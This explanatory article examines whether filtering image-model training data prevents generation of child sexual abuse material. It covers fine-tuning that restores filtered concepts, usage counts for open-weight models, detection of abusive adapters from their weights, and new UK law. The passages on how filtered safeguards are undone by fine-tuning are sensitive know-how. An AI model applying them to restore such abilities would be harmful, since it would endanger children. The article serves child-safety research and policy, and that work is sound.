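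A cartoon character is also an easy test for filtering by itself, because the character's exact colours and markings are arbitrary and a model can't work them out from anything else it has seen. Children resemble adults in most respects and differ from them gradually, and models can often produce sizes and shapes between or slightly beyond those in their training data. A model that had seen only adults might therefore come closer to depicting a child than Stable Diffusion came to depicting Sprigatito.

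The comparison is less clear for fine-tuning. A single character always looks the same, so 200 pictures may teach it thoroughly, but children vary in age, build and appearance, so teaching a model about children in general might take more. On the other hand, a model that has already learned about adults would not start from nothing. The test shows that fine-tuning can add a concept even after perfect filtering, but it doesn't measure how much work adding "child" would take.

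### Playgrounds, mothers and women

Pictures of children also show other things, so filtering them out removes examples of those things too. To see what the models lost, Creţu and colleagues generated 50 pictures of a playground, 50 of a mother and 50 of a woman with each model, and people again rated the results.

The effect on playgrounds depended on the dataset. With LAION-Face, raters' confidence that a picture showed a playground fell by 2.28 points on the seven-point scale, but with CC3M it did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that this is because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces at a playground are mostly children's, so the filter removed nearly all the pictures of playgrounds. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, which probably left enough pictures of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

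Mothers in the generated pictures looked older after filtering, by an estimated 12.5 years with CC3M and 8.8 years with LAION-Face. Koltermann adds that the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. Deleting pictures of children probably caused both changes, because women photographed with small children tend to be young, and the mothers in the remaining pictures are mainly older. Raters were more confident that the filtered CC3M model's pictures for "mother" showed an adult woman, perhaps because the model no longer had to draw a child beside her.

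The paper's introduction says that filtering made young women harder to produce, but the detailed results for "woman" show no significant change in age with either dataset. The filtered LAION-Face model did depict both women and mothers more often in paintings or other artworks than in photographs.

Most of the deleted pictures showed no child, so these false alarms could have caused the changes. To test this, the researchers trained two more models with filters that raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more children. With LAION-Face, mothers were no longer significantly older and women no longer looked more like artworks, so false alarms may have contributed to those changes. With CC3M, the more precise filter produced new problems, including fewer recognisable playgrounds.

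Oddly, the filter that deletes fewer pictures does more harm to the model's images of playgrounds. Chance may be part of the reason, because the study appears to have trained each filtered model only once, and two runs of the same training can differ. The large changes, such as the loss of playgrounds with LAION-Face and the ageing of mothers with both datasets, have plausible causes and are probably real. The smaller changes need to be checked with repeated training runs.

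General quality scores would not have shown most of this. The researchers scored the filtered and unfiltered models with CMMD, which, like FID, measures how closely generated pictures as a group match real ones. Only two of eight comparisons showed a significant difference. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable loss of quality when unsafe pictures were filtered out of a training set, but it too relied on overall scores. Its filter also removed only 1.2 percent of the pictures, compared with more than a quarter in the child-filtering study. A developer who filters out children should check related subjects one by one.

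Larger datasets would probably solve some of these problems, since more pictures of playgrounds and young women would remain after filtering. But more data would not correct proportions that the filter has changed. If a filter deletes most pictures of young mothers and few of older ones, the model will learn that mothers are older, however many pictures remain.

*Pristine Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to deleting whole pictures. During training, the method directs what the model learns about an unwanted concept into one set of parameters and everything else into another, and the developer then deletes the first set. In tests on general picture collections, models trained this way produced far less unsafe content than models trained ordinarily on all the data, and better pictures than models trained on the safe data alone. Such a model could in principle still learn about playgrounds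 from a photograph of a child at one. However, the tests did not cover children, and a developer could not lawfully apply the method to CSAM.

### From glasses to abuse material

The weakest part of the argument, as Creţu and colleagues acknowledge, is the inference that a model which produces images of a child wearing glasses could also produce CSAM. They cannot confirm this.

Adding glasses changes only a small part of the face, while sexual conduct involves bodies, poses and often several people, which are harder for image models to draw. The study also does not discuss that the filter probably missed some pictures of children wearing glasses, so the models may have been trained on the exact combination they were tested on. In a dataset cleaned of CSAM, the corresponding combination should be absent or extremely rare, so the model would have to combine the concepts itself. Both differences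 suggest that the attempt counts for CSAM could be higher than 12.

The proxy also covers only pictures with faces, and most of the people in them are clothed or visible only from the shoulders up. Abuse material does not always show a face. The experiment therefore can't show whether filtering changes how a model draws children's bodies, or how well people could judge age without seeing a face.

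Other limitations probably make filtering look more effective than it would be in a commercial model. The test models were small, worked at low resolution and were trained on far fewer pictures than Stable Diffusion. A more capable model should be better at combining concepts. The researchers also expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because the same detection rate would miss more pictures of children. They point out that LAION-Face, the larger of their two datasets, had the lower attempt counts.

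That last argument is weaker, because LAION-Face also has more faces and a higher share of missed children, so its size may not explain the difference. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model on 1 million and on 8 million pictures, with 1.2 percent of the pictures unsafe in each case, the rates of unsafe output were nearly the same, at 21.5 and 20.6 percent. When they kept the number of unsafe pictures at 96,000 but raised their share to 9.6 percent, the rate rose to 26.2 percent. Once a model has enough examples to learn a concept, their share of the data seems to matter more than their number. A filter that misses 6 percent of children may therefore work about as well on a billion pictures as on a few million.

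Creţu and colleagues used the U-Net of the first Stable Diffusion models and assumed that filtering would affect newer designs similarly, because it acts on the data. Friedrich and colleagues tested filtering on a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, a design much closer to that of current models. After they removed every picture that a safety classifier flagged, the model still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6 percent of their test prompts. Nine-tenths of the prompts were meant to provoke such pictures. Removing everything that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6 percent. With 3.6 billion parameters, the rate was 16.3 percent, almost the same as the smaller model's 16.6 percent.

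Too few unsafe pictures can have slipped past four classifiers to explain a rate of 13.6 percent. Friedrich's group concludes that the model combines harmless parts into unsafe pictures, the same ability that makes deleting only CSAM insufficient. But "unsafe" in their study covers everything from weapons and disasters to hate, and many such scenes are easy to assemble from ordinary objects. Filtering had a stronger effect on nudity and sexual content than on any other category, which suggests that it works best for things a model must have seen to draw. The researchers could not legally test CSAM either, and they warn against reading their results as evidence about it.

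Their models also lost some of the benefit of filtering after harmless fine-tuning. When they trained the fully filtered model further on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe, its rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. It was still safer than models that started with unsafe data and had the same fine-tuning. The rate may have risen simply because the pictures became more realistic, which makes unsafe content easier for a classifier to recognise.

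Creţu and colleagues studied filtering without any other safeguard. On a hosted service, each of those 12 attempts would also have to get past checks on the prompt and the finished picture, and the user could lose the account after repeated violations. The study also kept glasses in the training data throughout, whereas a developer can filter out both children and nudity, leaving the model with little of either to learn from. The study did not measure how many attempts it would take to get such a model to combine the two.

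## What protection does filtering give once the weights are public?

A developer may filter training data to keep records of real abuse out of training, to stop the model from producing abusive pictures by accident, to make deliberate misuse harder, or to make misuse impossible. Publishing the weights affects these aims very differently, and much of the disagreement about filtering comes from people judging it by different aims.

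### Four aims

Whether a developer has kept child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of training is settled before anyone downloads the model. Someone may later train a copy on CSAM, but the developer still hasn't used any. If the filter misses some, the developer has no good way to correct this after training. Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM calls for a strict guarantee that the images have no effect on a model's output, and current erasure methods offer only probabilistic guarantees. This justifies filtering out known CSAM, even though doing so seldom removes a model's ability to generate such images.

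There is also a privacy argument for leaving ordinary pictures of children out of training data, and it applies whatever happens to the weights. According to PBS, the Stanford report on LAION-5B questioned whether developers should train on any child's photograph without the family's consent, because US law protects children's privacy online.

Filtering can also realistically reduce accidental output. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide that the child-safety organisation wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human, says filtering should make a model less likely to produce abusive pictures from an innocent prompt. Every downloaded copy starts with this benefit, and a business that fine-tunes the model on harmless pictures may keep part of it, as in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues.

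No filter makes misuse impossible if people can train the model further. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) strongly defend filtering in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, but accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to produce sexual content. Thorn promises only to make misuse "more difficult". The dispute is about how much more effort misuse takes after filtering, and whether that is enough to matter.

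### How much to leave out

The answer depends partly on what the developer removes. The table compares four choices, assuming that the filter works well.

| Removed from the data | What the model can still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM only | Children and adult sexual content, which it may combine | Almost none |
| All sexual content | Children, and adults in ordinary scenes | Lawful nudity, including art |
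| Children, if the data also contain adult content | Adults and adult sexual content | Playgrounds, families and other scenes with children |
| All people | Objects, animals and landscapes | Most uses that involve people |

Thorn recommends that developers of open-weight models make their best efforts not to train the same model on both images of children and adult sexual content. Removing either one follows this advice, but a model trained without images of children can still learn to make sexual images of adults, so that filter does nothing against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Removing sexual content works against both NCII and sexual images of children, which may be why developers of general-purpose models have usually preferred it.

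Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, filtered their training data with open release in mind. They collected several hundred million pictures from the web and removed those that showed people, along with many violent pictures and hate symbols. They set their classifier to miss fewer than 1 percent of pictures of people, then checked it on 1,024 other pictures and found no misses. A sample of this size can't rule out that about 0.3 percent of all the pictures showed people the classifier had missed, which could be around a million pictures in a dataset this large.

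The researchers tried prompts designed to make the filtered model produce recognisable people, but none worked. Because the model had only 300 million parameters, they compared it with another small model trained on all the data. The filtered one was worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It also drew orange triangles and the recycling symbol less faithfully, although nobody had filtered those out. The researchers suspect this was because it had less data to learn from.

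The filtered model could still fill in missing parts of existing pictures, and Nichol and colleagues warned that people might misuse this. When they paired the model with a second one trained on unfiltered data, the two produced some face-like objects, but the second model gave similar results with another public image generator. *GLIDE* shows that thorough filtering can stop a small model from drawing people on request, but not how long that would last after release, because the paper reports no fine-tuning of the filtered model on pictures of people.

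### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI used LAION's adult-content scores to filter the training data for sexual content before releasing Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version produced better pictures overall but made celebrities and adult content harder to generate, and that the change was controversial.

According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, who led the company at the time, told critics that users could fine-tune the model on adult content, and that nobody had given a good reason for publishing a model that contained both adult content and pictures of children. The first answer implies that the filter wouldn't stop a determined user. The two answers are still consistent, because a company can refuse to supply a harmful combination ready-made without expecting to prevent it altogether.

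The filter also removed much more than sexual content. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users found it harder to get good pictures of people and complained. Within weeks, Stability AI loosened the filter to reduce false alarms and fine-tuned version 2.0 on the larger set of images. The result, version 2.1, produced better bodies and hands.

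The company had thus used fine-tuning to fill a gap left by its own filter. It had far more data and computing power than most users, so the episode doesn't show how much of either other people would need to do the same for sexual content. The 2.1 model card calls the filter only a partial remedy for the adult material in LAION-5B, and researchers later got the model to produce sexual images.

Still, few people seem to have used version 2 for adult content. Kamachee and colleagues searched a large site where people share modified image models and pictures made with them. They found more than 179,000 search hits for adult pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.x and 128 for version 2.x. The site also had 37,075 fine-tuned versions of 1.x for adult content, about 200 times as many as the 186 of 2.x.

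Most of that gap arose because people rarely used version 2.x for anything. Among the fine-tuned models on the site, there were 49 adult models for every 100 ordinary ones based on version 1.x, compared with 20 for every 100 based on version 2.x. Together with the overall gap, these ratios imply that ordinary models based on 1.x outnumbered those based on 2.x by about 80 to 1. The ratio of adult to ordinary models differed by a factor of only about 2.5.

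The filter may have caused some of version 2.0's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote users who said that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't make adult content. But it also had a different text encoder and was worse at celebrities and artists' styles, so people had several reasons to stay with version 1.5, which was still easy to get. If people who wanted sexual pictures kept using version 1.5, the filter prevented misuse of version 2.0 but did little to reduce misuse overall.

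### Do developers' choices affect misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that they do, and that video generators in 2025 were repeating the history of image generators in 2022. They counted search hits for ten popular families of open-weight video models in ordinary and adult Reddit forums, on the model-sharing site, and on an archive of that site. They then compared each family's share of the ordinary material with its share of the adult material.

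Two model families accounted for about 86 percent of the hits in the adult forums. One of them had 40 percent of the hits there and 16 percent in ordinary forums. On the sharing site and its archive, its share was 62 percent for adult material and 41 percent for the rest. The gap was much smaller among finished videos on the site, where it accounted for 94 percent of adult videos and 91 percent of the others.

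These counts are good evidence that misuse is concentrated, which would mean a handful of developers could affect much of it. They are much weaker evidence that filtering makes a difference. The developer of the family just described reported filtering all its training data for adult content, but gave no details. Another developer reported no safeguards against NCII in its technical documents, yet its model had 11 percent of the ordinary hits on Reddit and less than half a percent of the adult ones. The pattern reversed on the sharing site and archive, where the model had 2.5 percent of the ordinary hits and 5.9 percent of the adult ones.

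People may choose a model because it makes better videos, runs on cheaper hardware or has better supporting tools. Observing their choices is not enough to separate those reasons from the effect of a filter. The researchers also counted search hits, which include posts that only mention a model. They used all adult content as a stand-in for NCII because searching for NCII would have been legally and ethically risky.

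They acknowledge that they couldn't directly analyse how safeguards affect harm, because developers disclose so little. They wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply. They also point to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, which they don't know to have been used for NCII on a large scale. But OpenAI filtered that model's training data, checked prompts and pictures, suspended suspicious users and kept the weights private, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

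### A language model that resisted retraining

The best evidence that the effects of filtering can survive fine-tuning comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on biology that someone might misuse. They tested the models with questions about fairly harmless facts that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

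The filter first searched each document for listed terms, and documents with at least two could then go to a classifier that checked what they were about. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the search flagged, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

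A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 percent of the time. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

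O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, from related scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the post-training protection but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

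The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a lot, because extra steps cost little. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The roughly 24,000 documents they used, together with the accompanying test questions, cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering also didn't stop the models from doing well when a user's prompt included a passage with the answer. A post-training method that disrupts how a model processes harmful text helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

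### Why pictures may behave differently

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies, such as using toxic language. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern in other studies of language models. Filtering out a whole scientific field has had lasting effects, while filtering out toxic text or a narrower scientific topic has not. They also mention an ineffective filter for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the success in *Deep Ignorance* may depend on the details of the filtering method.

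A visible concept such as "a child" is neither a tendency nor a precise fact. A model usually can't work out a specific laboratory result from unrelated documents, but it can learn much of what it needs to draw a child from the pictures of adults that the filter leaves in place.

The tests also differ in how much a model has to learn. To recover in *Deep Ignorance*, a model had to learn enough separate facts to answer around a thousand questions. A visual concept appears in every picture of a fine-tuning set, so each picture reinforces what the model learned from the others. That would help explain why Stable Diffusion 1.4 could learn the cartoon character Sprigatito from 200 pictures.

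Access to data widens the difference further. O'Brien and colleagues count on expert material being expensive to collect. Ordinary pictures of children and lawful adult content are both common, so the need for data would slow someone retraining an image model much less. Current image models that edit uploaded pictures may also have the same weakness to supplied information, since the upload can contain what the model never learned.

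Filtering may protect better against sexual content, the category it reduced most in the tests by Friedrich and colleagues. A model may learn little about sexual content from pictures of clothed people, so this category may behave a bit more like precise knowledge. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects an image model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning. An experiment like *Deep Ignorance* on sexual content would fill much of that gap.

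### No protection or useful delay

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives open-weight models no protection. Thorn recommends separating depictions of children from adult content, specifically for open-weight models, and rates the measure "significant", the higher grade it reserves for game-changing measures. The two conclusions are not directly comparable because they rest on different standards and partly on different filters.

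Creţu and colleagues judge filtering by whether adapting a model for abuse takes about as much work as training one from scratch. Existing methods of adapting a model take less than an hour of computing, so filtering falls far short of that standard. Thorn considers only whether filtering makes misuse more difficult, and its rating is an estimate of the likely impact rather than a measurement. Thorn also warns in its guide that excessive filtering could damage a model's other abilities.

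Creţu and colleagues also did not test the other way to follow Thorn's advice, which is to keep children in the data and remove sexual content. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes how people used the open models and techniques behind increasingly realistic adult content to produce CSAM as well. This suggests that leaving adult content out of the training data removes something that matters to offenders, but not that they would find it hard to put back.

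Developers who filter training data tend to defend it as one safeguard among several. Black Forest Labs, for example, combines it with concept erasure, hoping to make harmful modification harder. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend filtering as part of a wider strategy.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that careful developers achieve little while unfiltered models remain available, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They compare misuse with online piracy, where removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined people could still find free copies. They also note that many people who make NCII are minors, who may be easier to deter.

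The comparison with piracy supports the idea that small obstacles change what casual users do. But someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants abusive pictures has no lawful substitute and may search harder. Filtering a new model's training data also prevents little if an old unfiltered model makes pictures that are nearly as good. The benefit should grow as new models improve and people stop using the old ones.

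Sharing reduces the delay further, because one person can modify a model and publish the result for everyone else. If the modification takes 100 hours and 10,000 people download the modified model, the extra work averages 36 seconds per person. A filter then delays most people only until someone shares a modified copy and they find it.

### What would settle the question

Suppose that making a certain kind of abusive picture takes effort $e_0$ with an unfiltered model and $e_1$ with a filtered one. Let $S(e)$ be the share of would-be misusers who are willing to spend at least effort $e$. Filtering then stops this share of them:

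$$S(e_0) - S(e_1)$$

Suppose an unfiltered model requires one hour of work and a filtered model requires three. If 600 out of 1,000 people would spend one hour and 450 would spend three, filtering stops 150 people. If the 600 are more determined and 590 of them would spend three hours, it stops only 10. Filtering adds two hours of work in both cases, so measuring how quickly fine-tuning undoes a filter cannot settle the dispute on its own.

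Researchers could measure the two efforts in a laboratory by training matched models with and without a filter, using harmless proxy concepts, and asking people with different levels of skill to produce an image of a set quality with each. As in a fair test of erasure, they should count all the work involved, not just computing time. They should also test models trained on data with both concepts filtered out.

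For sexual content, a developer may be able to test filtering more directly than with a distant proxy such as glasses. Thorn suggests checking separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can depict children, because a model that does both well and is good at combining concepts is probably dangerous. Where the law allows, a developer could remove adult content from the training data and measure how much work it takes to restore the model's ability to produce it, without attempting to produce CSAM.

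Many people who target a particular person already personalise a model with pictures of that person, whether or not its developer filtered the training data. The starting effort $e_0$ should include this work, so that only the extra work caused by filtering counts as protection. Creţu and colleagues detected no extra work in their small personalisation test.

Few developers have published comparable measurements. None of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied reported testing a model after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release. Results are also hard to compare because researchers measure resistance in different units, including training steps, tokens, computing power and human effort.

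Estimating $S$ is harder, because nobody can ethically release unsafe models at random to see who misuses them. Researchers could repeat the usage counts before and after each major release and compare filtered and unfiltered models of similar quality, age and hardware needs. If adult use of a filtered model catches up with that of unfiltered models within days, as modified copies spread, the delay probably does little good. If it stays low for a year while ordinary use grows, and people don't turn to older models for adult use instead, the filter has probably prevented some abuse.

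## What can be checked or controlled after release?

The obvious way to test a modified image model uploaded to a sharing site is to prompt it and look at the images, but this may be a crime if the site suspects that the model produces CSAM. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation without Generation* that in the United States even an unsuccessful attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful, whatever the tester's intention.

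Thorn suggests checking separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce adult sexual content, which avoids this problem. This suits a base model before release but is much less useful for a single adapter. If the base model already has both abilities, an adapter for watercolour landscapes may leave them in place, and the test would then flag it along with an abusive one.

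Sites can't rely on the uploader's description either. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports on the descriptions and technical records of 63,288 image adapters from a large sharing site. Only 21 percent of the adapters came with a detailed training record. Uploaders write the descriptions themselves, so even a full one may be false.

One large site suppresses CSAM in its own online generator but, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, still depends on users and outside organisations to flag harmful uploaded models. The site says it gained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month, far too many for people to check by hand.

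### How Gaussian probing works

In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn published a test called Gaussian probing, which generates no images. It measures how the denoiser responds internally to random noise when an adapter is attached.

The program feeds in a grid of random numbers without a prompt, and the denoiser starts removing noise as usual. At each step, the program records the numbers that a chosen layer produces, but it never turns the result into a picture. It repeats this with many random grids and averages the readings:

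$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ is one of the $m$ random grids, $T$ is the number of steps and $H^{(t)}$ is the layer's reading at step $t$. The resulting list of numbers is the adapter's profile. A classifier then compares it with the profiles of adapters whose training content is known.

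Suppose the layer produces only one number, and the program uses two grids and two steps. The readings are 0.3 and 0.5 for the first grid and 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The grid averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the profile is their mean, 0.5. If harmless adapters usually score around 0.2 and abusive ones around 0.5, the classifier flags this adapter. Real profiles have many numbers, and the classifier learns which combinations matter.

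The researchers explain why this should work with an approximation for small changes:

$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu) - H^{(t)}(0;\nu) \approx J_t\,\Delta$$

$J_t$ records how strongly each parameter affects the reading. Suppose an adapter changes one parameter by 0.1 and another by 0.4, and the effect on the reading per unit of change is 3 for the first and 0 for the second. The reading then changes by 0.3, all of it from the first parameter. The profile therefore reflects only changes that affect the model's calculations.

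Random noise is a natural input because a diffusion model starts every picture from it, and because the tester doesn't have to guess what a future user might type. Some related methods adjust the inputs to make the classifier more accurate. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to, because adjusted inputs might lead the model towards CSAM, and a court might see the adjustment as intent to generate it.

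### Accuracy and false alarms

The researchers first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography for each of three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. They varied the training widely so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting how an adapter was made. One test used adapters made from picture collections that weren't represented in the classifier's training data.

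Gaussian probing did well on this test, but a simpler classifier that read the adapter's parameters directly did better on two of the three base models. On those two models, however, the simpler classifier could also tell apart adapters trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures, so it was partly detecting the collection instead of the kind of content. Gaussian probing performed close to chance when both collections had the same kind of content, which is what a site would want.

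For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to adapters made to produce CSAM. The researchers never possessed these adapters or any CSAM. They compared the adapters with around 1,000 others from a sharing site that were made for ordinary and adult content.

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Detected | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | under 1% |
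| SDXL | 34 | 100% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | 4.21% |

The classifier also flagged roughly 2 to 4 percent of the adapters made for adult content as trained on CSAM. Some of these flags may have been correct, because nobody knows whether the training pictures included CSAM.

WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (2026), which reproduces MIT's announcement, describes the result as 100 percent accuracy. That is true only of the CSAM adapters, which were few. If the true miss rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 15 percent, a test of 18 adapters would still have about a 5 percent chance of missing none. For FLUX, a test of 74 adapters would have about the same chance if the true miss rate were 4 percent. These figures assume that the adapters were unrelated, but several may have had the same maker. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results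 as evidence that the groups can be separated, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

False alarms matter more at the scale of a sharing site. Suppose people upload 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are for CSAM. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the site would flag those 100 and 999 harmless ones, so about one flag in 11 would be correct. At the 4.21 percent rate measured for FLUX, about one in 43 would be correct. The FLUX rate matters in practice because Africa and colleagues found that 69 percent of the adapters in their sample were for FLUX models. That rate may improve, since computing and security constraints limited the FLUX test to four random grids per adapter, compared with 512 for the other two models.

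Reviewers can't settle a doubtful case by generating a picture, so a flag should lead them to hold back the upload and look at other evidence, such as its description, its sample pictures and the uploader's history. If the flag is wrong, an innocent hobbyist loses some time. Automatic deletion or a police report would be much harder to justify on a flag alone.

The test also checks only whether someone trained the adapter directly on abusive material. It doesn't measure what a base model can do without an adapter, which the researchers leave to future work. They warn that this kind of screening could become censorship without clear policies and human oversight.

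### Reading an adapter without running it

Africa and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a cheaper method in July 2026 that doesn't run the model at all. It looks for the strongest change that the adapter makes in each of a set of layers. In a simplified form, an adapter's effect on a layer's input $x$ is

$$\Delta W x = \gamma\,(a \cdot x)\,w$$

The list $a$ determines which inputs trigger the change, $w$ determines what the adapter adds, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Suppose $\gamma = 2$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. For the input $x = (3, 5)$, $a \cdot x$ is 3, and the adapter adds $(3.6, 4.8)$. For $x = (1, 5)$, it adds $(1.2, 1.6)$, a smaller change in the same proportions. The method extracts $w$ from each layer by standard matrix algebra, joins the results and gives them to a classifier.

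The researchers tested this only on harmless adapters. On 300 adapters trained on computer-generated faces, the classifier scored 0.993 at distinguishing children, youths and adults, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers' own version of Gaussian probing scored 0.967. Gaussian probing was slightly better at recognising seven kinds of subject, scoring 0.986 to the classifier's 0.976. Combining the methods raised the score to at least 0.993, so a site would have good reason to use both.

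The age classifier also correctly made no confident judgement about any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures. But it can only recognise children, so an adapter that a parent had trained on family photographs could score as high as a criminal one. A site would have to combine the age score with evidence of sexual content, and nobody has published a test of that combination on adapters made for CSAM. A safety team can build the classifier without access to any illegal adapter, which is the main advantage of the approach.

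### Permission to test

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would give authorised testers a legal defence when they test models by generating images. Without it, testers who created illegal images could face prosecution, according to the House of Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The defence also covers tests for NCII and extreme pornography, according to Hanson (2025) in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

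The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but the act doesn't by itself authorise anyone to carry out testing. Ministers must first make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The government's factsheet of May 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, still describes a power to permit testing and names no permitted organisation, so a British company may not yet be allowed to start.

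BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the plan as a way to assess models before release. For an open-weight model, this assessment would cover only the version the developer publishes. But the factsheet also says that ministers could let organisations possess models that offenders have adapted, to study what those models can do. These organisations could check whether the adapters that Gaussian probing flags are abusive, which is the evidence screening most lacks.

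US federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test whether a model can create CSAM, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A British authorisation would protect testers only under British law, so an American developer would probably have to rely on an authorised organisation in Britain to do this testing.

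### Laws against the tools

British law already prohibits making, possessing or sharing AI-generated CSAM. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence that applies to the models themselves. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program, electronic file or service for creating CSAM carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. People have a defence if they received such a tool without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no cause to suspect what it was. Work to prevent or investigate crime is exempt.

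The offence targets people who adapt models for abuse, and the factsheet states that it will not criminalise AI developers. A company that publishes a general image model is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted under it, even if others later misuse the model.

In late August 2026, the official text still showed this offence as not in force. The act leaves the start date to ministers, with separate decisions for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Until the offence takes effect, prosecutors will find it much harder to act against someone who has an abusive model but no illegal pictures.

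Rules on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) have developed faster. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, provisions on generators of fake intimate images took effect on 29 June 2026. The Home Office published guidance for police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

| Rule | Effect | Status |
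|---|---|---|
| UK offence on CSAM generators | Up to five years for making, possessing or supplying one | Passed April 2026, not in force in late August |
| UK testing defence | Ministers may authorise testers | Passed April 2026, depends on further regulations |
| UK offences on fake intimate image generators | Cover making or supplying such tools | Provisions in force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence of running an online service to facilitate child sexual abuse | Up to ten years | Passed April 2026, not in force in late August |
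| US law on generating CSAM | Bans generation, with no federal protection for testers | In force |

### Whom each control reaches

A sharing site can remove an abusive adapter before many people find it, without knowing who would have used it. Removal does not affect adapters that people never upload or have already downloaded. The factsheet mentions an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse, so some sharing happens on sites that would not agree to screen models.

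A site that unknowingly stores an abusive model does not commit the new British offence if it removes the model promptly after finding out. This gives sites a reason to remove abusive models they learn about, but it does little to encourage screening, because the protection doesn't depend on the site having searched. Other rules or public pressure would have to encourage that.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more control than model-sharing sites. They can filter prompts and pictures, screen any adapter a customer supplies and close accounts. These controls apply to people who lack the skill or hardware to run a model themselves, though some current models need only a consumer graphics card.

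Licences that require filters work mainly on identifiable businesses with customers and something to lose. They are unlikely to stop someone willing to commit a serious crime.

Criminal law is the only one of these controls that extends to a private copy on a home computer, but police first have to find the person who has it. Sellers are probably easier to trace than people who work alone, because they have to reach buyers and take payment. Some offenders make large profits from these sales, according to the factsheet. If someone shares nothing, police may start investigating only after a victim makes a report or in connection with another crime. A possession offence could then support a charge based on the model itself.

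### Compared with a hosted model

A developer that hosts its model instead of releasing the weights can apply most of these controls to every user. One of them, closing abusers' accounts, is now a legal duty for online platforms in the United Kingdom. In *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced on 16 November that platforms must remove users as soon as they share CSAM.

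| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking prompts and pictures | Covers every request | Covers only services that choose to do it |
| Closing accounts | Ends a person's access to that model | Ends access to one site or service |
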